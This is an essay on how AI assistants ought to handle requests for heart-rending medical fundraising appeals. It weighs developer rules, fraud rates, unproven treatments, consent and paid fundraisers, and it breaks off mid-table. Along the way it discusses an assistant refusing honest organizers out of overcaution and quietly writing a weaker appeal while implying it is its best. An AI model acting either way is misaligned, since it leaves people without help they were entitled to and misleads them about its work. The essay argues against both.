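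OpenAI's most specific limit on persuasion bars its models from writing content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, though they may write a persuasive speech for a general audience. There seems to be no equivalent rule for charity, so a version of the appeal for the patient's church is probably allowed. Some doubt remains because OpenAI also promises more generally not to let people use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. The document includes the note "Most persuasion is permitted by request", but only in an example where a user asks the model to change their own mind about taxes. Donors, unlike that user, have not agreed to be persuaded, so the note is weak support for writing appeals.

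OpenAI wants its models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and never to ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Models may still ask questions that improve the answer. For example, a model may ask which hospital is treating a user's sister because donors will want to know, but it may not demand the answer as proof that she exists. OpenAI leaves scams mainly to its usage policies and system-level measures, because whether a text is part of a scam depends on how people use it.

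The company has updated the document twice since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 changes mostly concerned teenagers, and the August 2026 changes concerned teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits. The summaries don't mention fraud or persuasion, so the October rules on both probably still apply.

Neither company's document appears to discuss charity appeals. The conclusions above about sisters, churches and donors are inferences from general rules, and someone at either company might reach different ones. Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' own rules, and the best average scores were 84% for an Anthropic model and 79% for an OpenAI one. Those models are long out of date, but both companies warn in their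 documents that their models may fall short.

### Arguments for and against helping

Most people who ask for this help probably have a real bill and too little money to pay it. Askell and Carlsmith count failing to support "people seeking access to important resources" among the direct harms of an unhelpful answer, and money for treatment surely qualifies. The strongest objection is that a better appeal may only shift donations from one person to another. If someone has $50 to give this month and two sick colleagues, a better appeal for one leaves less for the other. This weakens the case for helping but doesn't defeat it, because nobody knows how much of the extra giving is new, and refusing everyone doesn't send the $50 to the needier colleague.

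Relatives and paid copywriters also routinely help with such letters. An opponent could answer that a relative knows whether the patient is ill and will have to face the same donors if the story turns out to be false, whereas an assistant doesn't know this and has no reputation in the family to lose. That difference is real, but a hired copywriter is in nearly the same position as an assistant, and we expect copywriters to take the work and stick to what the client has told them.

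Refusing would most hurt the weakest and most tired writers. AI help probably adds only a couple of hundred dollars to a typical campaign, but $200 matters to a family that has raised $550, and the help also saves the organizer an evening.

The main argument against helping is that donors aren't in the conversation, so they can't tell the assistant which claims they want checked. They can still ignore the appeal or question the organizer, but they can't guard against a false statement they have no reason to doubt. Their absence is therefore a good reason for the assistant to be strictly accurate, but not to refuse to write the appeal.

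An assistant's mistakes are more serious when many people use it. A human ghostwriter who invents a tearful child for every story might mislead a few hundred people, while a popular assistant with the same habit could add one to thousands of fundraising pages. Askell and Carlsmith describe Claude's answers as more like policies than individual choices. But refusing to help is also a policy, and it would affect just as many families.

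The word "maximally" is harder to deal with because, taken literally, it would require an assistant to invent a relapse if that would raise $3,000 and the true facts would raise only $2,000. But hardly anyone means it literally. OpenAI asks its models to follow the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and a frightened sister wants to pay for treatment, not to publish a lie that her cousins would recognize. An assistant can take "as heartbreaking as you can" to mean as moving as the facts allow, and tell her that it has done so. Some truthful techniques are still unfair, such as piling guilt on the reader, but an assistant can leave them out and still write the appeal.

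These objections justify limits on what the assistant writes, but not a refusal to help an honest organizer. A case for refusing has to rest on dishonest organizers and how common they are.

### A thousand people send the same request

Askell and Carlsmith suggest imagining that 1,000 people have sent Claude the same message, and asking which response would be best given all of them. Their example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas. Most people asking are curious or worried about safety, the information is easy to find, and the few with bad intentions gain little, so Claude should answer. For some tasks, one dangerous sender in a million would be reason enough to decline. Other tasks are fine even if most senders mean harm, because they can't do much harm with the help.

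Askell and Carlsmith put no numbers on the benefits and harms in their example. Both are easier to estimate in fundraising than in most subjects, because money is a rough measure of each.

Suppose the 1,000 people all want a more moving version of a medical appeal. *Primary Health Conditions Among Medical Crowdfunding Campaigns in the United States* covers 122,682 GoFundMe campaigns that began between May 2022 and May 2023, with 90 days of donations for each. The campaigns raised an average of $5,133 and a median of $2,207. The average is the better figure here because the calculation needs a total for the whole group. The experiments on AI-written appeals imply a gain of 6% to 12%, or about $450 for an honest campaign.

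The figures for fraud are closer to guesswork. *Medical crowdfunding in a healthcare system with universal coverage* found two evidently fraudulent campaigns among 380 on the platform Leetchi, or about 0.5%. One asked for €6 million based on an unpublished discovery called "mitochondrial intelligence", and the other promised to let blind children see without using their eyes. Neither involved a faked illness, which is much harder to spot by reading a page, so the true share was probably higher. We can assume a share of 2%, which makes 20 fraudsters among the 1,000 senders. We can also assume that AI help brings each of them $1,500, more than three times what an honest organizer gains, because fraudsters have no true story to tell.

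Helping everyone then brings the 980 honest campaigns $441,000 and the 20 fraudsters $30,000. If a stolen dollar does as much harm as an honestly raised dollar does good, the assistant should clearly help. The answer flips when the share of fraudsters reaches

*f* = *B* / (*B* + *H*)

where *B* is the benefit of helping one honest organizer and *H* is the harm of helping one fraudster. With these numbers, *f* is 450 / (450 + 1,500), or 23%.

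More pessimistic assumptions lower that figure quickly. Cheated donors may give less to the next family, so a stolen dollar would do more harm than an honest dollar does good. Much of the extra money that honest appeals raise may otherwise have gone to other campaigns. And an assistant might enable a fraud that would not otherwise have happened, in which case the harm is everything the fraud raises. Each row of this table adds one assumption to those above it.

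| Assumption added | Benefit per honest organizer | Harm per fraudster | Fraud share at which the answer flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all dollars count equally) | $450 | $1,500 | 23% |
| A stolen dollar does three times as much harm as an honest dollar does good | $450 | $4,500 | 9% |
| Only a quarter of the honest gain is new money | $112.50 | $4,500 | 2.4% |
| The fraud would not exist without AI help, and raises $5,000 | $112.50 | $15,000 | 0.7% |

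With 20 fraudsters in 1,000, helping is well ahead in the first two rows, barely ahead in the third, and behind in the last. The weights are invented, and readers who distrust them can substitute their own. I would not want a policy to depend on the difference between 2% and 2.4%.

Two considerations push the threshold for declining back up. Refusing prevents harm only if the person gives up, and someone planning a fraud is probably more likely than an exhausted parent to try another assistant. The calculation also leaves out that a dollar may do far more for a family facing foreclosure than it did for the donor.

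The share of requests that are fraudulent also depends on what the message contains. It is probably well under 2% among people who paste in two pages of hospital dates and ask for a better opening, but it could easily be over half among people who want a first-person story about a sick child for a page going live tonight and give no name or diagnosis. An assistant that accounts for these differences will do better than one that applies a single rule to every appeal.

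### Fraud

Zenone and Snyder (2019), in *Fraud in Medical Crowdfunding*, collected 52 publicized cases, mostly through news reports. In 29 cases, people faked or exaggerated their own illness, and in 7, someone else's. Another 8 involved impersonation, and in the last 8 the money went to something other than its stated purpose. Because these are cases that somebody caught and publicized, they show what kinds of fraud occur, but not how often.

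The most common type of fraud is also very hard to detect from the text. Reinan (2018) reported on a Minnesota man who admitted faking cancer and raising more than $23,000 through GoFundMe and benefit events. He spent the money on marijuana, liquor, video games and dart tournaments. His notes to an assistant would have looked like a real patient's. Misuse of donations is even harder to detect, since the appeal may have been entirely true when the organizer wrote it.

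An assistant can sometimes spot signs of impersonation, such as a request to rewrite a news story about someone's accident in the first person. Even then, the user may be a neighbor who has the family's permission. The assistant can ask how the user knows the family and how the money will reach them, and include the answers in the appeal. Donors need this information anyway, and many campaign pages don't make clear how the organizer knows the family.

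In 2018, GoFundMe described fraud on its site as minuscule. Ira Rheingold, who directed the National Association of Consumer Advocates, told Reinan that he didn't think anyone had "got their arms around it".

 A platform can only count the frauds that come to light, so any rate it gives is a minimum.

Zenone and Snyder's cases predate assistants that can write a convincing page about an illness the user has never seen. This kind of help probably matters more to someone impersonating strangers in bulk, who needs many pages with different voices and details, than to someone faking cancer among friends who already trust them. Bulk fraud leaves traces, such as one account asking for dozens of first-person appeals from different patients. A hospital charity might send similar requests, so volume is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove fraud. OpenAI's decision to handle scams at the system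 level makes sense, since a single conversation may not reveal the pattern.

An assistant can check whether a story is consistent, and may notice that the treatment doesn't fit the diagnosis or that the costs don't add up to the goal. Most such errors will be innocent, because tired people misremember things, and the assistant can raise them as an editor would. Checking whether the story is true is much harder. With web access, an assistant can confirm that a hospital exists, but not that the patient is in it. Asking for a copy of the bill would not help much, because a fraudster can fake one and an honest organizer may not have it available.

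Askell and Carlsmith accept that Claude will sometimes help the wrong person. Someone who lies to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for the result, and Claude doesn't have to act as the last line of defense. This is less reassuring in crowdfunding, where nobody oversees what campaign pages claim. But the platform knows which bank account receives the money. An assistant built into the platform could use such information, so the operator can reasonably expect more of that assistant.

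Declining makes sense when the request itself reveals the deception. The user might admit that nobody is ill, ask for an invented patient on a live fundraising page, or want a letter from a doctor who never wrote one. In a similar example from OpenAI, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should decline, then offer to help the user appeal to the insurer or contact the hospital's billing department. Likewise, if a real patient asks for a fake letter, the assistant could offer to write an honest appeal and a note asking the doctor for a real letter.

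An assistant that holds back should say so. Askell and Carlsmith rule out giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best Claude can do. So an assistant that doubts a story should not quietly write a dull appeal, which would cost an honest organizer money without their knowing why.

### Honest appeals for unproven treatments

Some organizers believe every word of their appeal for a treatment that doesn't work. In 2018, Ford Vox and colleagues published a study in the medical journal JAMA on crowdfunding campaigns for five unproven or potentially dangerous treatments. They searched four platforms in late 2017 for American and Canadian campaigns from the previous two years and found 1,059, nearly all on GoFundMe (Devitt, 2018, *Study: Medical Crowdfunding Can Pose Major Patient Risks*).

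| Treatment | Campaigns | Raised (approx.) | Average per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeopathy or naturopathy for cancer | 474 | $3,460,000 | $7,300 |
| Hyperbaric oxygen for brain injury | 190 | $785,000 | $4,100 |
| Stem cells for brain injury | 188 | $1,250,000 | $6,600 |
| Long-term antibiotics for "chronic Lyme disease" | 114 | $690,000 | $6,100 |
| Stem cells for spinal cord injury | 93 | $590,000 | $6,300 |

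The campaigns asked for more than $27 million in total, according to MinnPost's *Crowdfunding sites raise millions for dubious treatments, study finds* (2018). Vox and colleagues warned that stem cell injections for brain injury can cause strokes, infections or death. They thought some patients had probably been harmed, but had no way to measure the harm.

Crowdfunding for alternative cancer care has continued. *Crowdfunding for Complementary and Alternative Cancer Treatments in Tijuana, Mexico* (Snyder, Zenone and colleagues, 2024) found 360 campaigns from 2022 and early 2023, nearly all for treatment at clinics in Tijuana. They raised about $5.3 million in total. The median campaign raised $7,685, around three and a half times the median for American medical campaigns in roughly the same period, although many of the Tijuana campaigns had been running longer and their goals were much higher.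 A typical goal was $45,000, and only 6% of campaigns reached theirs. By the time of the study, 67 of the beneficiaries had reportedly died.

Making these appeals more persuasive could also mislead people who never donate. In 195 of the 360 campaigns, organizers argued that the Tijuana clinic offered the most effective treatment, sometimes citing figures such as a success rate of over 90%. Snyder and colleagues point out that friends and relatives read this as a personal testimonial, which makes it good advertising for the clinic. Some of those readers will later have cancer themselves.

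Donors aren't always so receptive. *COVID-19 Misinformation and Social Network Crowdfunding* reports that campaigns for alternative COVID-19 treatments raised 2% of what they asked for, compared with 12.5% for conventional care. Of 133 campaigns that sought alternative treatments or opposed public health mandates, 71 contained verified false information. An assistant that makes false claims sound credible might remove some of the doubt that protects donors.

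Although an assistant can't check whether an illness is faked, it can check the evidence for a treatment and raise any problem before anyone has given money. Platforms mostly act later, if at all. Their rules can work. GoFundMe banned campaigns for the Hallwang clinic in March 2019, and *Crowdfunding for complementary and alternative medicine* credits the ban with the clinic's near absence from a later sample. But Leigh Turner, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, told MinnPost that most sites disclaimed responsibility for campaign content and told users to do their homework.

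The developers' rules point toward telling the organizer that the treatment lacks evidence and then helping with most of the appeal, though this is again an inference. OpenAI lets its models explain that a practice has no supporting evidence, but not condemn it outright or try to talk the user out of it. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to respect people's choices about their own lives, and to take care with alternative medicine because it can do harm. They also accept that a patient may not want to hear the odds. But an organizer is about to ask other people for money, often on someone else's behalf, so the assistant should normally mention the lack of evidence at least once.

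How much an assistant should help after that depends on what the treatment might displace. In the Tijuana study, 161 of the 205 campaigns that gave a cancer stage were for stage 4 disease, and many organizers wrote that doctors at home could not offer a cure. A dying patient who understands this and still wants to go isn't deceiving anyone. An assistant can write that appeal if it presents the treatment as unproven and leaves out the clinic's success rate. Attributing the figure to the clinic would not be enough, because donors would still believe it.

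An early-stage patient who plans to skip effective treatment is in much more danger, because people who choose alternative medicine over conventional cancer care die at far higher rates. Only 9 of those 205 campaigns were for stage 1 or 2 cancer, so a rule against helping in such cases would affect few people. Appeals for children's treatment need similar caution, since children can't make the choice themselves. *The ethics of crowdfunding in paediatric neurology* describes parents who seek futile or harmful treatments because they are misinformed or desperate, and notes that complications can bring large costs later.

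If a family wants to raise money for a stem cell injection into an injured brain, the assistant should decline to promote the procedure and explain why. It can still offer to write an appeal for rehabilitation, equipment or lost wages. It can also tell the family that real stem cell trials exist and that, according to Vox and colleagues, patients don't have to raise money to take part, although they may need help with travel.

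## Who is asking and who will benefit

The organizer in the leukemia example wants money for her sister. An assistant shouldn't be more cautious if the sister sends the request herself, even though she would be asking for money for herself. It can give a patient as much help with persuasion as it gives anyone else, and hold her to the same rule against false statements. Who the writer is should affect how much the assistant needs to know about permission, the source of the story, and payments that donors can't see. A patient writing about her own illness usually raises the fewest of these concerns.

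### Patients who write for themselves

The argument for stricter limits on patients starts with their motive to exaggerate. A patient who calls her tumor inoperable when the surgeon only called it difficult may gain thousands of dollars, and she has no co-author to object. She may also say something false without lying. She knows her pain and lost wages better than anyone, but frightened people mishear doctors, and she may wrongly believe "I'll die without this." An assistant that makes her whole appeal more moving will also make any mistaken claims in it more moving.

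When a woman writes "Please help me pay for my chemotherapy," readers can at least see what she stands to gain, and they can discount the rest of her appeal accordingly. If the assistant also tones down her draft because of her self-interest, her appeal is discounted twice for the same bias.

But while readers can allow for some self-pity in a patient's description of chemotherapy, they can't partly discount her diagnosis, which is either true or false. Readers who can't tell honest patients from dishonest ones will also discount what both say. Neither problem justifies a weaker appeal for the patient than for her sister, since a false diagnosis does as much damage in the sister's version. An honest patient can also regain some trust by giving details that readers can check.

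Consent is simpler when the patient writes the appeal herself, because she can decide what to publish about her own body. But her story may expose other people, such as a husband who drinks or a daughter who may have inherited the disease.

A patient who writes her own appeal also has the most to lose from a refusal. Kenworthy and colleagues suggest that other people often start campaigns because the patient is too ill or too ashamed to do it. She has overcome the shame and may have nobody else to write the appeal. An assistant that told her to find a spokesperson would favor patients with articulate friends, who already have an advantage.

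### How patients' own campaigns do

Campaigns that patients run for themselves seem to attract fewer donations than campaigns that other people run for them. Kenworthy and colleagues compared the two, controlling for the recipient's race and gender and for whether they were a child. The table shows their estimates converted to percentages.

| Organizer | Number of donations, compared with patients' own campaigns | Same, with the organizer's Facebook friends held constant | Average gift, compared with patients' own campaigns |
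|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | +41% | +46% | +$13 |
| Other close relative | +79% | +81% | +$7 |
| Friend or distant relative | +45% | +47% | +$13 |

The differences in average gift could all be due to chance. The differences in the number of donations are less certain than they look, because they come from the same kind of model that made the results on race look too certain. A rough correction makes the margins of error about ten times wider, which leaves only the range for other close relatives just above zero.

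If the gap is real, distrust is only one possible cause. A sister who runs a patient's campaign can ask her own colleagues and neighbors as well as the patient's. Patients who run their own campaigns may be those who have nobody to do it for them, and some will be too sick to keep posting. They had more Facebook friends than parents or other close relatives did, but that count is a poor guide to how many people would send money. Donors also gave patients about as much as they gave anyone else, which is a little surprising if they doubted what the patients wrote.

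### First person or third

Experiments on narrative voice come closer to isolating distrust, because they change only who seems to be telling the story. Sepehri, Duclos and colleagues (2021) ran four field and laboratory studies for *The Power of Indirect Appeals in Peer‐to‐Peer Fundraising* and found that first-person appeals raised less than third-person appeals, which seemed to come from somebody else. Readers found the first-person versions less credible.

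ESSEC Knowledge's *What makes a crowd-funding campaign successful?* reports that in more than 9,000 GoFundMe campaigns, third-person pronouns were associated with $620 more per campaign and first-person pronouns with $682 less. Those figures can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the organizer, because a page that says "she" was usually set up by someone else, whose friends may also donate. Experiments can isolate the wording. In one, participants read an appeal for Brianna, a young hockey player who had suddenly lost her mother and needed money for her education, written with either "I" or "Brianna" and "she". The third-person version drew more donations, and a final study with four different campaigns found the same pattern.

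The experiments that Chicago Booth describes add another variable, whether the fundraiser is a person or an AI. In the first, 345 participants each read one of four appeals for a fictional girl with a serious illness. They could keep or give 100 tokens, which the researchers later converted into real money.

| Fundraiser | First-person story | Third-person story |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 50.2 tokens given | 74.7 tokens given |
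| AI | 69.8 tokens given | 44.8 tokens given |

Human fundraisers did much better with the third person, as Sepehri and colleagues would have predicted, but AI fundraisers did better with the first person. Thomas Talhelm, one of the researchers, had expected an AI speaking as "I" to put people off.

A second experiment tested the cause with 355 participants and an appeal for a student who had lost her parents and owed money for medical care. Empathy for the person in need, not credibility, explained the pattern, which contradicts Sepehri and colleagues. In a third experiment, with 663 participants and a disaster appeal, the pattern disappeared when the text described an anonymous group instead of a named person. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Fundraisers* (2025) calls this a boundary condition, meaning that the choice of voice matters only when donors can picture a specific person.

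The human row of the table applies to an organizer who drafts with an assistant but posts under her own name, because her readers see a human fundraiser, while the AI row applies to a charity's chatbot that asks for money itself. A gap of about 25 tokens is suspiciously large, because it would mean that changing the pronouns raises donations by half, when rewriting the whole text has changed them by a few percent in other experiments. Participants were again giving away money they had just received, and they were giving it to a stranger.

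*Ladies First, Gentlemen Third! The Effect of Narrative Perspective on Medical Crowdfunding* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest test, a randomized field experiment with more than 1.2 million potential donors on a leading Chinese medical crowdfunding site. Appeals in the third person worked better for male patients, and appeals in the first person worked better for female patients. The choice mattered more to people who had rarely donated before or who had few friends among the campaign's donors, so it may make little difference to an organizer's closest friends. Attitudes to men and women who ask for help differ between countries, so the gender difference may not hold elsewhere, but it is enough to rule out "always use the third person" as advice.

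A better reason not to give patients that advice is that it could mislead readers. ESSEC Knowledge calls the wording "one easy tweak", and Sepehri and colleagues point out that the writer can often choose the voice. But if readers trust the third person because they think somebody else is vouching for the patient, then a patient who writes "Brianna needs your help" about herself gives them a false belief about who is speaking, even if every fact in the appeal is true.

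An assistant should keep a patient's appeal in the first person unless someone else is actually running the campaign. If the patient wants the benefit of a second voice, she can ask a friend to run the campaign or to add a few signed lines about how they know her. A sister can ghostwrite the appeal in the patient's voice only if the patient has read the text and agreed to it.

### Relatives and friends

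Donors may trust relatives more than they should. A wife who writes that her husband can't afford his treatment may seem like an impartial witness, but she shares his mortgage and would lose the house too. A father may want the money more than his son does. A neighbor gains nothing but may know very little about the illness beyond what someone at church said. The simplest remedy is for the appeal to state the writer's relationship to the patient, so that readers can judge the writer's stake and how much the writer is likely to know.

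People close to a patient can still be wrong about the medicine. *The ethics of crowdfunding in paediatric neurology* reports on 171 GoFundMe campaigns for onasemnogene abeparvovec, a gene therapy that costs about $2.1 million a dose and treats spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles. Twenty of the pages wrongly called it a cure. Most of their organizers probably believed it. This kind of exaggeration comes from love at least as often as from greed, and a parent who has spent months fighting for a drug is a poor judge of how well it works.

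Relatives also write about someone else's health. The organizer can ask an adult patient who is awake what to publish. If the patient is unconscious, the closest relative has to guess, and a sensible guess leaves out anything the patient would be embarrassed to find online later. For example, donors need to know that a patient had a stroke and can't work for six months, but not that he was drunk when it happened, unless leaving it out would mislead them about what they are paying for.

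Children are the hardest case because they can't agree, and because organizers reveal so much about them. *The ethics of crowdfunding in paediatric neurology* cites a study of 100 campaigns for children:

| What the campaign revealed | Share of campaigns |
|---|---|
| The child's face | More than 90% |
| Medical history, such as diagnoses and past treatment | 52% |
| Age | 42% |
| Daily struggles | 40% |
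| Full name | 30% |

Many of the photos showed the child during treatment, for example with a breathing tube. GoFundMe has encouraged organizers to use identifiable photos, describe the situation in detail and seek press coverage. Once this is public, the family may be unable to take it back, and if the child survives, classmates and future employers may be able to read it.

The paper accepts that parents may make this decision for their child, within limits, but says that friends and other relatives may not and should get explicit permission. This is right but incomplete, because a parent's permission protects the parent's authority and does little for the child's privacy, as the paper concedes. For example, an aunt could get the mother's permission and still publish something her nephew will hate when he is fifteen.

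An assistant can reduce the damage without making the appeal much weaker. It can use only the child's first name, which still gives donors the particular person that the Booth experiments suggest they need to picture. It can describe the diagnosis and treatment plainly and leave out the bedwetting. Friends of the family will recognize him anyway, but a stranger who searches for his full name ten years later will be less likely to find the page. The parents can decide to include more detail, but the assistant should not add intimate details on its own initiative to raise more money.

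An assistant that refuses to help a patient's relative is usually refusing to help the patient too. A man on a ventilator can't write his own appeal, and if the assistant won't help his brother because he isn't the patient, the man has no one to write it for him.

### A charity's employees

An employee who writes a hospital charity's winter letter has a weaker personal motive to exaggerate than a patient, since one good letter won't change her salary. But she has fundraising targets, and she has probably never met the child in the letter. She is working from a colleague's notes, perhaps about a family that spoke to the charity a year ago. She may be tempted to improve the story by merging two children into one or moving the diagnosis to Christmas Eve.

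The Fundraising Regulator's *Code of Fundraising Practice* (2025), which took effect in the United Kingdom on November 1, 2025, requires charities not to mislead donors by leaving out information, giving inaccurate information or exaggerating. Charities must have evidence for any claim that readers are likely to take literally. Every case study must represent a real situation, and the charity must tell readers if it has changed any details. The charity must first get clear and informed permission from anyone readers could identify from a case study, or try to get it from the estate if that person has died. It also needs permission to use photographs of children, which must come from a parent or another responsible adult if the child is under 13.

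A family's permission means less when the family depends on the charity. Parents whose daughter is in the charity's hospice may feel unable to refuse its press office, and they will rarely say so. An assistant can't detect this, but it can ask whether the family has seen the final text, which at least gives them another chance to object.

The code isn't legally binding, and it doesn't cover personal causes. Its example is someone raising money for a pet's operation, and an appeal for a sister with leukemia would also fall outside it. So a professional fundraiser with an employer, a press office and a regulator works under detailed rules, while an exhausted relative on GoFundMe has only the platform's terms to follow. An assistant shouldn't expect that relative to do the paperwork, but several of the rules are easy to follow.

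A charity that raises money for a specific purpose has to say what will happen if it collects more or less than its target. A similar statement would be particularly useful in appeals for expensive treatment. Families who crowdfund for a child's treatment can feel bound to go through with it because donors have paid for it, even after the medical advice changes. If the original appeal says that any money left over will go to the child's other care, the parents can change their minds more easily.

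Refusing to help a charity with a fundraising department does less harm than refusing in the earlier cases, because the charity can write its own letter. Many charities are run by a few volunteers with no fundraising staff, so this reasoning doesn't apply to them.

### Paid fundraisers

The Association of Fundraising Professionals (AFP) bans its members, who raise money for charities, from working on commission. AFP's *Code of Ethical Standards* (2023) allows bonuses and merit pay. Under its position paper *Professional Compensation* (2024), pay "may never be based on a percentage of funds raised" and members must also turn down finder's fees.

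AFP opposes commission mostly because of how it can affect the fundraiser's judgment. Someone on a 20% commission may put their own income ahead of the charity's mission, press for quick results regardless of the donor's interests, and steer donors toward gifts that pay out soonest. Donors who feel that pressure, and know that part of their gift goes to the person asking, may permanently lose trust. Commission can also reward fundraisers for gifts they did nothing to win, such as a stranger's bequest, and it gives paid staff a reason not to bring in volunteers, whom AFP considers essential to good fundraising.

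British rules rely more on disclosure. The Fundraising Regulator tells charities only to give "appropriate consideration" to how they pay fundraisers and whether it fits their values, which doesn't rule out commission. But the law in England, Wales and Scotland requires professional fundraisers to tell donors, before they hand over any money, how the fundraisers' pay is calculated and how much they will get, or an estimate if they don't know. Northern Ireland has no such law.

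AFP's objection to private gain doesn't justify stricter limits on beneficiaries who write their own appeals, though it is the best professional support for that view. Taken literally, it would condemn every patient on GoFundMe, since they keep nearly everything they raise. AFP wants to protect a charity's purpose from a worker's private interest. When a patient raises money for her own surgery, there is no separate purpose to protect, because donors give in order to benefit her. AFP's concern about pressure still applies, since a patient with a bill due on Friday has every reason to push people to give today. An assistant can watch for that in her draft, as it would in anyone's.

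An assistant has most reason for caution when the user is a paid fundraiser. If a freelancer takes a fifth of what a leukemia campaign raises, donors who read "every dollar goes to Anna's treatment" are being cheated even if everything about Anna is true, because they can't allow for a financial interest they don't know about. The assistant should refuse to write that line and offer to state the fee. It can also mention that the professional fundraisers' association forbids commission and that a flat fee would avoid the problem. It doesn't need to refuse the whole job, because the patient may have hired the freelancer for help with writing, just as others use an assistant. But little is lost if it does refuse, since a freelancer who is paid to write should be able to do so without an assistant.

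A fundraising platform has a similar interest. GoFundMe probably earns more in tips when appeals work better, so a drafting tool on its site benefits the company as well as the organizer. The Fundraising Regulator notes that some online platforms meet the legal definition of a professional fundraiser. It expects platforms that host charity campaigns to show donors their fees before asking for card details. A platform's interest is spread over millions of campaigns, so it has little reason to want a lie in any one of them, but more reason to want all of them to be a bit more insistent and revealing than the organizers would have chosen.

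### What to ask before drafting

Four questions cover most of what an assistant needs to know about the people involved:

- Who is the money for, and how do you know them?
- Do they know about this page and agree to it? (For a child, do the parents?)
- Is there anything they would want left out?
- Will anyone be paid out of the donations?

The last question is only for charities, freelancers and people running a campaign for somebody they don't know, because asking a mother raising money for her child whether she is on commission would be insulting. The assistant rarely needs to ask all the others, since an organizer who writes "my sister wants me to do this and has sent me her notes" has already answered two of them. Each question helps improve the appeal, and none requires the user to provide proof.

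The assistant can be flexible about when it asks questions, since an appeal doesn't harm anyone's privacy until the organizer posts it. Before it starts, it usually only needs to know who is speaking and for whom, and it can often tell from the request. It can leave gaps in the draft for anything missing and ask about permission underneath, where the organizer will see the question before publishing. But if someone who isn't the parent wants to reveal a child's name and medical history, the assistant should ask first or leave those details out until it has an answer.

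For someone in distress, even four short questions can be too many. Financial Advisor's *America's Health Care Crisis Is a Gold Mine for Crowdfunding* describes a woman with seizures who had lost her insurance and had ten days of medication left. She could barely speak when she saw a clinician named Weisbart, who attributed this to terror rather than the seizures. Weisbart thought she could never have used crowdfunding "because she was literally beside herself". If she had typed three broken sentences into an AI assistant and it had replied with a form to fill in, she might have given up. It would have been better for the assistant to write a short, plain appeal from what she gave and ask her to correct it.

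She turned out not to need an appeal. Weisbart told her the clinic could mail her the drug for $40 instead of $1,500, and she became calm and lucid. An assistant that has reason to think a cheaper source exists should tell the patient before asking her anything.

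## Choosing how to appeal to donors' emotions

An organizer who asks for a heartbreaking appeal usually leaves the assistant to decide which feelings to aim for. The assistant can use the same notes to make readers sad about the patient, fond of her, worried about a deadline, or ashamed that they haven't given yet. Some of these choices are unfair to readers, and the evidence that any of them raises money is weaker than most fundraising advice suggests.

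### What makes an emotional appeal manipulative

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Suppose the assistant writes this sentence for the woman whose sister has leukemia: "If you scroll past this, my nephew may grow up without his mother."

According to one account, manipulation gets people to act by bypassing their reason. A sentence saying that a boy could lose his mother is suspect on this view, because it pushes readers to give before they have thought. But the boy's possible loss is also a reason to give, and feeling upset is part of understanding that reason. A rule against every sentence that moves people would forbid condolence letters. Almost any appeal offers some reason to give, so a rule against only those sentences that offer none would allow nearly all appeals.

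A second account treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to get someone to make a mistake. The mistake can be a false belief or a feeling out of proportion to the facts. The word "may" keeps the sentence literally true, but the sentence still suggests that one reader's decision could determine whether the sister lives. If her insurance covers the chemotherapy and the campaign is for rent, that suggestion is false.

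On a third account, manipulation is pressure that falls short of force. The manipulator attaches a bad consequence to saying no, which here is feeling responsible for a motherless child. That would be pressure even if the hospital really had stopped treatment for lack of money. A stranger can close the page without anyone noticing, so the pressure on them is mild. It is much greater on a cousin who gets the sentence in a private message and will see the family at Christmas.

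No single account covers every case, since nagging doesn't have to involve a mistake and flattery is hardly pressure. But an assistant can often satisfy the second and third accounts at once. "My nephew is six, and he asks every night when his mother is coming home" is just as sad, but if it's true, it doesn't trick or blame anyone. It would be objectionable only under a very strict version of the first account. The trickery account is the most useful in practice, because an assistant can compare a sentence with the organizer's notes but can't observe how a reader reaches a decision.

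### The "accurate and relevant" test

Askell and Carlsmith define manipulation as influence by illegitimate means that bypass people's rational agency, which sounds like the first account. But they allow Claude to appeal to emotions in ways that are "accurate and relevant", which is closer to the second. An appeal is accurate if the facts justify the feeling it arouses, and relevant if it bears on the decision whether to give. A paragraph about the death of the sisters' father ten years ago might be accurate but irrelevant, unless his care used up the family's savings.

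The test is one of the honesty rules, so it covers Claude's own influence on the people it talks to, not the help it gives users. Askell and Carlsmith judge that help by the harm it would do. They would let Claude write a research report on manipulation tactics, for example, but not help someone manipulate another person into self-harm. A fundraising appeal lies somewhere between the two, so applying the test to it needs an argument.

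The argument is that donors need the same protection whoever signs the page. Askell and Carlsmith compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. Someone who gives $50 out of a fear the facts don't justify loses the same $50 whether Claude was writing as itself or for the sister. Claude has to count that loss as a harm, and the test is a good way to find the sentences that cause it, which the sister probably didn't ask for.

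The best objection is that Claude has a strict standard because a huge number of people talk to it and need to be able to trust it, whereas the sister is one frightened person speaking for her family. Readers expect her to plead and would find a balanced letter from her strange. If an assistant held her to its own standard, her appeal would be weaker than one a neighbor wrote with help from a friend in marketing.

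This objection counts against requiring strict relevance, but not against requiring accuracy. The sister doesn't have to mention other patients who need money, and she can write about her father because she wants to. But readers can't correct for an exaggerated prognosis any more than they can for a false diagnosis. An assistant writing for someone else should therefore be strict about accuracy but lenient about relevance.

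Askell and Carlsmith also rule out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. That rule is harder to apply to fundraising, because one of its oldest techniques may depend on a bias.

### One named person

Charities often build a letter around one child, relying on the identifiable victim effect, the reported tendency to give more to one named person than to a group described by statistics. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported the best-known experiments on this effect in *Sympathy and callousness* (2006). They paid people around a university in Pennsylvania $5 each to fill in a survey about technology, then gave them a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. Some letters had figures about hunger in Africa, such as the three million children short of food in Malawi. Others had a photo and a short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali.

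In the first study, with 121 participants, people gave more than twice as much when the letter was about Rokia. Half of the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics, and the difference almost disappeared among them. In the fourth study, with 165 participants, some people first answered questions about their feelings and others did arithmetic.

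| What participants did before reading the letter | Average gift, Rokia | Average gift, statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | $2.83 | $1.17 |
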